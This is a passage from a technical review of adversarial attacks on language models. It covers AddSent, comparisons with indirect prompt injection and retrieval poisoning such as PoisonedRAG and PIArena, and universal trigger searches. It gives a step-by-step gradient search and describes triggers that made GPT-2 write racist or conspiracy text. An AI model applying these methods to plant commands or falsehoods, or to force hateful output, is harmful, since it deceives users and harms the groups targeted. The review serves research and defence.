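Jia and Liang's attacker is in much the same position as someone attempting indirect prompt injection. Both control only the material the model reads, and the victim is the person asking. Jia and Liang presented their work as a stricter test of whether models understood language, not as a warning about such an attacker, and mentioned security only briefly, with spam filters as the example. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a survey of attacks on text systems, listed AddSent as a sentence-level attack, a label that does not distinguish users who alter their own input from outsiders who alter a document.

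The resemblance is weaker in what the attacker has to know. AddSent builds its sentence out of the question, so the attacker must guess what people will ask, whereas a planted command can be written to work whatever the question is. (Universal triggers later removed this requirement for some questions.)

AddSent differs from prompt injection mainly in what the added text does. AddSent's sentence contains a false candidate answer, so the model still answers the user's question, but incorrectly. Prompt injection requires a model that can follow instructions in the added text, which these models could not do. If the paragraph had contained an order to recommend a certain website, BiDAF could at most have copied some of those words as its answer.

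Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, ran what is almost the same experiment with a command in place of the false answer. They took paragraphs from SQuAD and three similar datasets and added a second question at the end, which the paragraph also answered. The models had orders to ignore any instructions in the paragraph. Li and colleagues measured which question a model answered with the ratio

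A / (A + A′)

where A is its accuracy on the user's question and A′ its accuracy on the planted one. A model that answered only the user would score 1. Of the eight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 were the most robust. Zephyr-7B was the least, although it followed instructions better than many larger models on a standard benchmark. The paper defines accuracy under attack as Jia and Liang did but does not cite them.

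An attacker can also use a command to get a false answer. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) generates planted instructions that stay as close as possible to the user's task and change one answer or claim. For example, an attacker could add a line to a biography of Nikola Tesla telling the model to say that he moved to Chicago. If the model obeys, the result is the same as with a successful AddSent sentence, but the attacker gets it by giving an instruction.

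Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, compared planting false statements with planting commands. They attacked programs that search a large database for passages relevant to a question and pass them to a language model. For each question, they planted five short passages supporting a false answer they had chosen, such as a report that Tim Cook had become head of OpenAI. On one dataset, with 2.7 million genuine texts in the database, the model gave the chosen answer 97 per cent of the time. When they instead planted commands to give that answer, the figure fell to 62 per cent, partly because the search found the commands less often. On a second dataset, where the search found nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, the figures were 99 and 93 per cent.

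Zou and colleagues' passages contradict the truth, unlike AddSent's sentences. A model that reads AddSent's sentence carefully has no reason to change its answer, but it cannot tell by reading carefully that a report about Tim Cook is invented.

Defences against planted commands do much less to stop such passages. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on questions from Zou and colleagues' first dataset. Planted commands, which asked for things like phishing links and fake error messages, succeeded 49 per cent of the time. SecAlign++, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, reduced this to 5 per cent, and PISanitizer, which cleans the retrieved text, reduced it to 10 per cent. Planted false answers succeeded 81 per cent of the time without a defence, 58 per cent against SecAlign++ and 67 per cent against PISanitizer. These false passages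 need not contain any instruction for a defence to find, and neither defence can check whether a passage is true.

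## Universal triggers: one phrase that works on any input

Jia and Liang's attacker had to know the question before writing the misleading sentence, and attacks on single texts needed a new search for each one. In 2019 two teams removed both limitations by finding universal triggers. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) named these triggers in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* and built them for classifiers, a reading-comprehension model and GPT-2.

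### Universal perturbations of images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, who introduced the idea for image classifiers, looked for a pattern of pixel changes, v, that met two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(F(x + v) ≠ F(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The pattern can be no larger than ξ, which keeps it almost invisible, and it must change the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images x.

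To build the pattern, the team went through a set of photographs one at a time. Whenever the pattern failed to change a photograph's label, they added the smallest further change that would. If the pattern then exceeded the size limit, they reduced it. They tested the finished patterns on six networks, using 50,000 other photographs. The patterns changed between 77.8 and 93.7 per cent of the labels while altering no pixel value by more than 10, in pictures whose largest value averaged about 250. Most of the altered photographs ended up with one of a few labels, although the team had not aimed at any particular one.

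### Universal words for text classifiers

Moosavi-Dezfooli also worked on the first version for text, with Behjati and other colleagues. They presented it in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* at a conference in May 2019. They looked for words that would raise a classifier's average loss when added to any input. They started with random words and updated them on one sample text at a time. For each text, they moved the embedding of each added word one step along the gradient, then replaced the word with the one whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to the result.

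The main target was an LSTM trained on AG's News. An LSTM is a network that reads a text word by word and updates a running summary. Adding the single word "abandonware" to the start of every item reduced its accuracy from 93.4 to 49.7 per cent. Three words reduced it to 25.4 per cent, while five words picked at random reduced it by only about 5 points. Two variants of the network were still 87.9 and 89.1 per cent accurate after a single word was added, but three words reduced these figures to 25.2 and 28.5 per cent.

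With four categories of equal size, a classifier that gives every item the same label is right 25 per cent of the time. The classifier here came close to doing that, because the added words pushed items of every category into Science/Technology. As with the images, a search for any error had led to one dominant label. When the team chose the label in advance, some labels were harder to produce than others. Ten words aimed at Science/Technology reduced accuracy to 26.5 per cent, compared with 38.0 per cent for ten words aimed at Sports.

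*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists a third attack from 2019, in which Gao and Oates added the same small vector to the embedding of every token in a text. An attacker who can only send text cannot alter embeddings this way.

### What a trigger search minimises

Wallace and colleagues released their paper in August 2019 and described Behjati's project as parallel work. They covered more tasks and used a faster search. For a target output y*, they looked for the trigger t that minimises

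E_x[L(F(t ⊕ x), y*)]

Here t ⊕ x is the trigger followed by the input x. The loss L is low when the model outputs y*, and E_x is the average over all inputs of the relevant kind, such as positive film reviews. In practice the attacker estimates this average from a sample.

Minimising the average loss favours triggers that work on many inputs. Suppose one trigger gives the target label a probability of 0.99 on one review and 0.01 on another, while a second trigger gives it 0.6 on both. With L = −ln p, their average losses are about 2.3 and 0.5, so the search would choose the second trigger. If there were only two possible labels, that trigger would change the predicted label on both reviews.

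The search has six steps:

1. Choose a length for the trigger and fill it with a common word, as in "the the the".
2. Put the trigger in front of each text in a batch and run the model. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of each trigger token, and average it over the batch.
3. Starting with the leftmost trigger token, score every token in the vocabulary by the dot product of its embedding and the average gradient. A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.
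4. Keep the k tokens with the lowest scores. Wallace and colleagues set k between 20 and 100.
5. Try each of these tokens in the trigger and measure the true loss on the batch. Keep the best version or, in a beam search, the best few.
6. Move one place to the right and repeat. After the last place, start again with a new batch, until the trigger stops improving.

The scores in step 3 come from HotFlip's estimate, without the term that depends only on the current token. That term is the same for every candidate, so omitting it does not change their ranking. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack that plants documents for language models to retrieve, still uses this shortcut.

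A small example with two-number embeddings shows one step. The current token's embedding is (0, 0), and the average gradient is (−2, 1).

| Candidate's embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −2 × 1 + 1 × 0 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | −2 × 0 + 1 × 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) | −3 |

The search tries (1, −1) first because it has the lowest score. If k is 2, it also tries (1, 0), but not (0, 1), which should make the loss worse.

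### Why the search checks the true loss

If the loss in this example is currently 5, the scores predict a loss of 2 for (1, −1) and 3 for (1, 0). But the gradient is reliable only for small steps, so the true losses could be 4.5 and 3.2, and the search would then keep (1, 0). *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses a similar search to find tokens that language models handle badly, avoids large steps by considering only tokens whose embeddings are close to the current token's.

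Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how good the gradient estimate is on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They were looking for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the model, not attacking it. Among the shortlisted tokens that helped, those with the best scores were hardly more common than those with middling scores, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When the team picked tokens without using the gradient, many that helped had poor scores. Measuring the true loss therefore removes bad tokens from the shortlist but cannot recover good tokens that the estimate left out.

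Wallace and colleagues found that trying several candidates at each position, instead of taking only the top-scoring one, greatly improved their triggers. Beam search, which keeps several versions of the trigger at once, made little or no difference for classifiers but helped considerably with reading comprehension.

They also tried a search like Behjati's, which converged more slowly. In the example above, that search would move from (0, 0) against the gradient to (2, −1), then choose the candidate closest to that direction, which is again (1, −1). The two methods would disagree if there were a fourth candidate at (3, 0), because it would have the lowest dot product, −6, but (1, −1) would still be closer in direction. The dot product favours long embeddings, for which the estimate may be less reliable, so checking the true loss matters more.

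Both searches need texts from the task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, reduced this to a single text, which the attacker could write by hand. They made several slightly different copies of the text's embeddings, for instance by adding random noise, and averaged the gradients over these copies. In most of their tests, their triggers were more than half as successful as those from Wallace's method. *MINIMAL* (2021) also describes how to build triggers without the task's data.

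### Sentiment and inference

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a film-review classifier to make it label positive reviews as negative. They excluded sentiment words from the trigger, since "awful" in front of a review would be a good reason to change the label. A three-word trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. One word reduced it to 46 per cent, and ten words to 13 per cent.

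They also attacked classifiers built on ELMo, a model that computes each word's embedding from its context. ELMo has no fixed table of word embeddings to score, so the search built the trigger one character at a time, starting from "aaaa" and using only letters and punctuation.

When Li and colleagues applied Wallace's method to other classifiers, for sentiment and news, using three-word triggers, its success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the network, its embeddings and the dataset. The triggers are easy for a person to notice because they are usually strings of unrelated words. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), Song, Yu and colleagues used a text generator to find triggers that read more like ordinary English phrases.

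The next target was textual entailment, where a model labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The attacker added one word to the start of the second sentence in each pair from the SNLI dataset. On one model, "nobody" reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.49 to 0.03 per cent. On another, Decomposable Attention, it reduced accuracy from 89.46 to 0.15 per cent, and the model classified 99.43 per cent of these pairs as contradictions. Adding "sad" instead made the same model classify 94.19 per cent of them as neutral, so the attacker could control which wrong label the model usually gave by changing the word.

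The attack did not work well in the opposite direction, from contradiction to entailment. The best word against contradiction pairs, "impress", reduced Decomposable Attention's accuracy from 84.80 to 63.79 per cent, but almost all the errors were neutral labels.

These figures probably overstate how often the models were clearly wrong. "Nobody a man is sleeping" is ungrammatical, but a reader could take it as a denial that a man is sleeping. "Contradiction" is then a defensible label if the first sentence is about a sleeping man. If "sad" describes the man and the first sentence does not mention his mood, "neutral" is also defensible. This objection applies less to the film-review result because the team had excluded sentiment words.

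### Reading comprehension

In the reading-comprehension attack, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model give a false answer they had chosen. They used SQuAD paragraphs and BiDAF, as Jia and Liang had, and built separate triggers for questions beginning with "why", "who", "when" and "where". Each trigger contained the false answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions and "january 2014" for "when" questions. They searched for the words to put around this answer, then placed the whole trigger at the start of every paragraph.

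BiDAF gave exactly the attacker's chosen answer in about 32 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on the type of question. This is a stricter measure than Jia and Liang's, which counted any wrong answer as a success. One trigger also works on many paragraphs and on many questions that start with the same word.

The words around the false answer made the trigger much more effective. When the team added only the false answer, BiDAF gave it for 16.9 per cent of "where" questions, compared with 46.7 per cent with the full trigger. For "why" questions, where the target was a violent phrase, the false answer alone succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time.

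The team then replaced the false answers without changing the surrounding words or running a new search. With "los angeles" in place of "new york", the "where" trigger succeeded 49.2 per cent of the time, and the triggers for the other three types of question succeeded between 40.8 and 45.3 per cent with their new answers. The false answer is the payload, and the surrounding words make the model choose it. An attacker could therefore search once for the surrounding words and reuse them with new payloads. A prompt injection can be reused in the same way if its author keeps the words about ignoring earlier instructions and changes the request that follows, although the payload for BiDAF could only be a phrase to copy.

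### Racist text from GPT-2

The last target was a plain language model, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Wallace and colleagues looked for a six-token prefix that would make it write racist text. They started from "a a a a a a" and considered 100 candidates for each position. GPT-2 reads word pieces, and a new piece can combine with its neighbours so that the software splits the text differently. The team therefore turned the trigger back into text and split it again after each replacement. With such short triggers, this rarely caused problems.

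The attack targeted a kind of content rather than one fixed sentence. An attacker who wants a model to produce abuse doesn't need particular wording. Forcing one exact sentence would also be much harder, especially because GPT-2 normally picks each token at random from the likely ones.

The team wrote 32 racist statements as examples of what they wanted. Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, who later repeated the method, give the loss as

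L = E_y[Σᵢ ln(1 − p(yᵢ | t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))]

Here y is one of the example statements, yᵢ is its i-th token, t is the trigger, and p is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to yᵢ after the trigger and the earlier tokens of y. The loss falls as the example statements become more probable.

This formula gives little weight to improbable words. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the usual loss, −ln p, by 2.3, but it lowers ln(1 − p) by only 0.009. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers −ln p by 0.6 and ln(1 − p) by 1.6. The search therefore gains most from raising the probability of words that are already fairly likely after the trigger, and almost nothing from making the rare words of a particular statement slightly more likely.

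The resulting trigger was a nonsensical string that included the name of a racial group. The team generated 100 samples from it, labelled them by hand, and judged 63 per cent to be explicitly racist and 98 per cent to be about race, offensive or both. The group's name alone produced explicitly racist text in only 2 per cent of samples. The trigger still produced hateful text when the name was replaced with another group's, and the original trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 three times the size.

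The 63 per cent figure is uncertain. Each sample received one of four labels, but the published shares add up to 110 per cent, so at least one of them is wrong. The team also acknowledged that such labels are highly subjective. In these 100 samples, GPT-2 received only the trigger, without any user text. The paper gives examples where racist text follows a harmless user input, but it does not measure how often this happens.

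Heidenreich and Williams tested whether the method worked for other subjects. They chose vaccine safety, climate change, the shape of the Earth and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. For each subject they wrote one set of target sentences supporting a claim, one opposing it and one mixing the two. They built 50 triggers from each set and generated 20 samples from each trigger.

| Subject | Samples on the subject, average of 50 triggers | Samples on the subject, best trigger |
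|---|---|---|
| Vaccine safety | 83–88% | 100% |
| Climate change | 73–86% | 100% |
| PizzaGate | 17–50% | 50–95% |
| Shape of the Earth | 6–19% | 55–75% |

The ranges cover the three sets of target sentences. The large differences between the average trigger and the best one are a reason for caution about Wallace's result, which describes a single trigger. But an attacker can run the search many times and use only the best trigger.

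A sample counted as a success in this table if it was about the right subject, whatever position it took. The attacker had less control over the position than over the subject. Triggers for climate change tended to produce text that accepted human responsibility for it, and triggers for vaccine safety tended to produce text against vaccines, even when the target sentences took the opposite side. Choosing different target sentences at most weakened these tendencies. For PizzaGate and the shape of the Earth, the position taken in the target sentences did affect the position of the output, but far fewer samples were about the subject.

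## Why universal triggers work, and where they fail

A search can find a universal trigger without showing why it works. Wallace and colleagues looked for the reasons in each task separately. They found that the training data mostly explained why triggers work for textual entailment, but it did not explain why they work for reading comprehension.

### Shortcuts in the training data

To create SNLI, the entailment dataset, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three sentences for each: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' sentences contained clues to the label. A simple classifier that read only the new sentence, without the caption, chose the right label 67.0 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for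 always guessing the most common label.

To find the clues, the team used pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often a word w and a label c occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, c) = ln [p(w, c) / (p(w) · p(c))]

Suppose a word appears in 300 of 300,000 sentences, and a third of all sentences are contradictions. If the word were unrelated to the label, about 100 of the 300 would be contradictions, and the PMI would be ln 1 = 0. If 270 are contradictions, the PMI is ln 2.7, or about 1. The team also added 100 to every count so that very rare words could not top the list by chance.

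The words most associated with contradiction included "nobody", "no", "sleeping", "tv" and "cat". Saying that someone is asleep contradicts a caption about almost any activity, and many of the photos showed dogs, so changing the dog to a cat made a sentence false. "Outdoors" and "animal" were associated with entailment, perhaps because the workers' instructions paired a sample caption about two dogs running through a field with the true sentence "There are animals outdoors."

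Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in SNLI by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label, then looked up their triggers. All ten triggers they listed for contradiction were above the 97th percentile for that label, and "nobody" ranked highest of any word. Eight of the ten for neutral were also above the 97th percentile for their label, but only four of the ten for entailment were, and the attacks aimed at entailment had largely failed. The team suspected that models predict entailment mainly when the two sentences share many words. A trigger cannot create that overlap because it is the same for every pair.

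They then skipped the search and put high-PMI words in front of entailment pairs. "No", "tv" and "naked" reduced the accuracy of the Decomposable Attention model from 89.46 per cent to 2.26, 1.45 and 3.77 per cent. An attacker with a copy of the dataset could therefore have found good triggers by counting words. An attacker can also find triggers with the model and no dataset. *MINIMAL* does this by generating texts that the model classifies as confidently as possible, then searching for triggers on those texts. One such trigger reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.95 to less than 0.6 per cent.

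In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) tested the rival explanation that words such as "nobody" change a text's meaning so that the new label is correct. They attacked a classifier that judges whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Eight of their 18 best one-word triggers were negations. On supported claims, triggers aimed at "refutes" reduced the classifier's F1, here calculated from labels, from 0.938 to an average of 0.060. When the search for triggers also had to keep the claim's meaning similar, the average was 0.702, so most of the drop depended on changes in meaning. Such changes cannot fully explain the results on SNLI, since "tv" and "naked" do not negate anything.

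*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar clues when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the sentences. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction in SNLI.

### Reading comprehension and the type of question

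For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each type of question and the four words on either side of the correct answer. "Because" had the highest PMI of any word before the answers to "why" questions, and it was also in the "why" trigger. But the same trigger contained "how", which never appeared in the four words before those answers.

The team then built triggers from high-PMI words alone. For each question type, they made 20 versions by surrounding the false answer with words drawn at random from the top ten, then kept the version that worked best on average across five models. The table shows how often BiDAF gave exactly the false answer. Its last row comes from a separate test with new false answers.

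| Text added to the paragraph | "Why" | "Who" | "When" | "Where" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer alone | 0.6% | 13.8% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| False answer among high-PMI words | 0.0% | 25.5% | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| False answer among words from the search | 31.6% | 48.3% | 44.0% | 46.7% |
| New false answer among the same searched words | 44.5% | 40.8% | 45.3% | 49.2% |

High-PMI words helped with "who" questions but made little difference for other questions. Simple word associations therefore explain only a small part of the triggers' success.

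The type of answer a question calls for also helps explain why the triggers work. A "when" question calls for a date, and a model can often find the answer by looking for one. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) studied this shortcut in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* by cutting questions down to their first few words. Wallace and colleagues cut every question to its question word, such as "who?", and added the triggers. BiDAF gave the false answer to 100 per cent of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0 per cent of "why" questions.

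Without the rest of the question, the model has no information to distinguish the true answer from another name or date. The full question provides that information, which is probably why the triggers succeed less than half the time in normal use. Sugawara and colleagues' figures also show that the question word alone is rarely enough to find the right answer. BiDAF answered 67.9 per cent of full SQuAD questions exactly right, but only 7.0 per cent when given just the first word. Matching the answer type cannot fully explain the 100 per cent success rate, because many paragraphs contain several names or dates, and the model always selected the one in the trigger.

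The order of the surrounding words mattered more for some triggers than for others. Shuffling them reduced the success rate of a "where" trigger from 42.9 to 34.8 per cent on average, but that of the "why" trigger fell from 31.6 to 1.7 per cent. The "why" trigger worked slightly better at the end of the paragraph (37.4 per cent) than at the beginning, while the triggers for the other types of question worked less well there.

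### Separating the trigger from the payload

The last row of the table is the most relevant result for prompt injection. In that test, Wallace and colleagues changed only the payload, replacing the false answer with a new one but keeping the surrounding words that the search had chosen to promote the original. The success rate rose for three types of question and fell only for "who" questions, from 48.3 to 40.8 per cent.

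The test used only one new answer for each type of question, and each was the same kind of phrase as the one it replaced. For example, "april 2015" replaced "january 2014", and "jeff dean" replaced "donald trump". Because BiDAF relies so much on the type of answer, a date in the "who" trigger would probably have failed. It may also have been easier to make BiDAF select some of the new answers. The published comparison can't rule this out because it does not include their success rates without the surrounding words.

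The GPT-2 trigger still worked with another racial group's name, but it allowed a narrower range of changes. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, found that nationalities also worked in place of the name, but only five of 100 random English words did. Word order mattered here too. Only six of the 24 possible orders of the trigger's four words produced coherent racist text, and five of those six had the group's name last.

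They suggested that such a trigger works because GPT-2 represents it similarly to the text the attacker wants. To test this, they averaged the model's final-layer representations of the tokens in each sentence and compared the results. The racist trigger was close to the statements used in the search and to other racist text, and further from positive sentences about the same groups. Triggers meant to produce text opposing vaccination or claiming that the Earth is flat were also close to sentences that took the opposite side. This fits Heidenreich and Williams's finding that an attacker could control the subject of GPT-2's output more easily than its position. However, the comparison does not show that this similarity causes the output.

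### Transfer between models

Triggers based on a shortcut in the data should work on any model trained on that data. Wallace and colleagues built their SNLI triggers using two models and tested them on a third, which used ELMo embeddings. The trigger "nobody" reduced the third model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.88 to 0.50 per cent, almost as low as on the first two.

Triggers transferred much less consistently in reading comprehension. The "why" trigger succeeded 31.6 per cent of the time on BiDAF, the model used to build it, and 49.7 per cent on a version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings. The ELMo version was already more susceptible, since it gave the false answer to 12.9 per cent of "why" questions even without the words that surround that answer in the trigger. The "who" trigger's success rate fell from 48.3 per cent on the original BiDAF to 4.2 per cent on the ELMo version. The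 "where" trigger's fell from 46.7 per cent on the original BiDAF to 9.4 per cent on a third model, QANet.

One reason a trigger can fail on another model is overfitting. The search chooses some words that exploit peculiarities of the original model but have no effect on another, or weaken the attack. Removing any token from a trigger lowered its success on the original BiDAF, but on the ELMo version, removing the punctuation and the word "known" from the "why" trigger raised its success from 49.7 to 72.9 per cent. Finding which tokens to remove required repeated queries to the ELMo version, so an attacker would need the same access.

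Searching on an ensemble of models reduces overfitting without access to the target. The attacker averages the models' gradients or losses, so that a word that helps on only one model scores lower. Wallace and colleagues trained a second BiDAF from a different random starting point and searched on both. For "who" questions, the trigger's success rate fell from 48.3 to 34.4 per cent on the original model but rose from 15.4 to 33.5 per cent on a version of BiDAF that reads characters. Across the three target models and the "who", "when" and "where" questions, success rose in seven of nine cases. The search for "why" questions returned the same trigger as before.

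Sentiment triggers also transferred between different kinds of network. Song and colleagues built triggers on an LSTM and tested them on BERT, where they lowered accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones. The larger version of GPT-2 produced explicitly racist text in 58 per cent of samples, compared with 63 per cent reported for the smaller one. None of these models had the safety training of the chat models that attackers later targeted.

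### Detecting gibberish

Wallace's sentiment trigger was "zoning tapping fiennes". Song and colleagues pointed out that a program could easily spot it, because its words appeared 14 times on average in the training data, compared with 6,700 times for the words of normal reviews. A more general test uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

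Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token tᵢ given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Strings of unrelated words have higher perplexity than ordinary sentences, so a filter can reject any text whose perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold.

A perplexity filter has trouble with short triggers. In Atanasova and colleagues' test, adding one word raised the average perplexity of a claim only from 11.92 to 12.96. The standard deviation among unaltered claims was 45.92, so a threshold low enough to catch the triggers would also have rejected many unaltered claims.

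For longer triggers, attackers can search for fluent phrases. Song and colleagues used a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Unlike tokens, those numbers can change in small steps, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly. The team kept the list close to its starting point because the generator writes worse text further away. They ran the search from 256 starting points and chose the final trigger by its effect on accuracy and its GPT-2 loss (the logarithm of its perplexity). One result was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under eight-word triggers from both methods.

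| Texts under attack | No trigger | Wallace's search | Fluent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0% | 15.5% | 27.0% |
| Negative reviews | 82.6% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Entailment pairs | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neutral pairs | 86.5% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Contradiction pairs | 79.8% | 23.0% | 26.8% |

Making the triggers fluent weakened the attack by at most about 11 points. On SNLI, the fluent triggers even had a lower loss under GPT-2 than the original sentences, so a perplexity filter would not have caught them. People were harder to fool, judging 44 per cent of the texts with fluent triggers natural, compared with 23 per cent for Wallace's method and 83 per cent for real text. The trigger for entailment pairs may again have changed the correct label, since "some black women taking the photo last month" adds a claim that most captions do not support.

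Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification*, used BERT to propose trigger words and also found a lower success rate. Their triggers made an LSTM misclassify 74.0 per cent of short negative reviews, compared with 84.3 per cent for Wallace's method. On long negative reviews, the figures were 51.3 and 65.2 per cent. Triggers from both methods contained words such as "genius" and "heartwarming", so some of this success came from adding praise to a negative review.

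The same problem is more serious in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Its method keeps Wallace's search but allows only certain sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective and noun, and penalises high perplexity. It reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91 to 4 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for Wallace's search in the same test. But the method did not exclude sentiment words, and one of the triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Adding only "bad bad bad" reduced accuracy to 38 per cent.

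### Planting decoys for the search to find

Fluent triggers still come from a search, and a defender can interfere with that. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, planted decoy triggers in a classifier so that an attacker's search would find them first. The defence has three steps:

1. Choose decoy words for each label, such as "queen gambit" for positive.
2. Add the decoy to some of the negative training texts, label these copies positive, and train the classifier on them together with the normal data. The decoy is now a very effective trigger, so a search for words that produce the positive label tends to end there or at similar words.
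3. Train a second classifier, the detector, to recognise texts with decoys from the values in the first classifier's last layer. It can also catch words that are only similar to a decoy.

Against attackers who didn't know about the decoys, DARCY detected up to 99 per cent of attacks, and in most cases raised false alarms on less than 2 per cent of normal texts. It hardly affected the classifier's performance on normal text. The method relies on the attacker's search, so it doesn't offer the same protection against a phrase that someone writes by hand.

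Le and colleagues then tested attackers who ignored the 20 best candidates at each step of the search, to avoid any that were suspiciously effective. DARCY usually caught half of these attacks or fewer with one decoy per label, but it caught between 85 and 100 per cent with five, though false alarms reached 9 per cent in one test. Another attacker knew that decoys existed and trained a copy of the detector to avoid them. This reduced detection to nearly zero with one decoy per label, but DARCY still caught over 98 per cent of the attacks with ten or more.

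An attacker with access to the real detector could use it to search for triggers that it missed. Detection then fell sharply, regardless of the number of decoys. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) later reported that a new kind of trigger reduced detection on one set of film reviews from 92–100 per cent to 2–50 per cent, depending on the network.

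## Forcing translation and dialogue models to say chosen words

Wallace and colleagues' trigger made GPT-2 write a chosen kind of text rather than a chosen sentence. Between 2018 and 2020, other researchers tried to make translation, summarisation and dialogue models output chosen words.

### Why a sentence is harder to force than a label

An attacker who wants a news classifier to give a certain label only has to make that label more probable than three others. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 30,000 words could in principle write about 6 × 10⁴⁴ different ten-word sentences. It computes the probability of a sentence y, given an input x, one word at a time:

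p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If a model picks words at random according to their probabilities, an input that gives each of ten chosen words a probability of 0.5 will produce the whole sentence only about once in 1,000 tries. Many programs instead always take the most probable word, which is known as greedy decoding. The attacker then needs an input that makes the right word the most probable at all ten steps. If another word is more probable at any step, the model continues from that word, and the rest of the sentence is likely to change too.

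Some sentences may be impossible to force from a model with any input. Under greedy decoding each input has only one output, so ten-word inputs cannot produce every eleven-word sentence. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, remarked that sequence-to-sequence models cannot generate some sentences. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, proved a similar result for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Almost no token sequence beyond a certain length is the greedy output for any prompt, however long the prompt. Most sequences of that length are gibberish, though, so the proof is little guide to whether an attacker can force the short, plain sentences they are likely to want.

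Forcing a model to produce an exact sentence was so hard that researchers mostly set easier goals, such as getting one word into the output or getting a reply that resembled the target.

### Removing or replacing a word in a translation

In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned an Arabic phrase meaning "good morning" into "attack them", which led to the wrongful arrest of a Palestinian. The software had treated one word as another that differed by one character. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) studied how an attacker could cause such errors on purpose.

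They trained models to translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English, reading the source text character by character. To choose edits, they used the gradient estimate from HotFlip, and they also let the attacker swap neighbouring letters. The attacker could have three goals, each with its own use of the loss J:

- To cause any error, maximise J(x, y), where y is the correct translation.
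- To remove a word t from the translation, maximise J(x, t), the loss on that word alone.
- To replace t with another word t′, minimise J(x, t′).

An edit could not turn a word into another word in the model's vocabulary, because the changed output might then be a correct translation. For example, if an attacker changes the German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), the model is right to translate it as "nude".

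Random edits damaged translations almost as much as edits guided by the gradient. When the team inserted a letter into every word of the French text, the BLEU score fell from about 37 to 4.7 using the gradient and 4.9 using random letters. They argued that such tests are a poor way to compare attackers. The gradient made a clear difference when the goal was to remove a particular word from the translation. Successful attacks of this kind on French text changed 1.9 characters on average, compared with 7.7 for random edits.

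Replacing a word was much harder. In one successful attack, misspelling "Psychotherapeut" as "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath". But in the main test, the target word was always the one the model had ranked second at that point. When the target was the word ranked 100th, the success rate fell more than tenfold. The attacker was therefore mostly choosing among errors the model was already close to making. The models were also weak translators. In the same example, the model had mistranslated "violin maker" as "wizard maker" even before the sentence was altered.

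Training on altered text helped against general errors, raising the French model's score under gradient-based edits from 5.4 to 31.9 while hardly changing its score on clean text. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test whether this training also stopped attackers from removing or replacing chosen words.

Such an attack could harm a reader who relies on the translation, for instance by removing "not" or "joked". It could also harm the person who wrote the original, as in the Facebook case. People could also use word removal harmlessly, to keep names in their own messages from being translated.

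### Seq2Sick and chosen keywords

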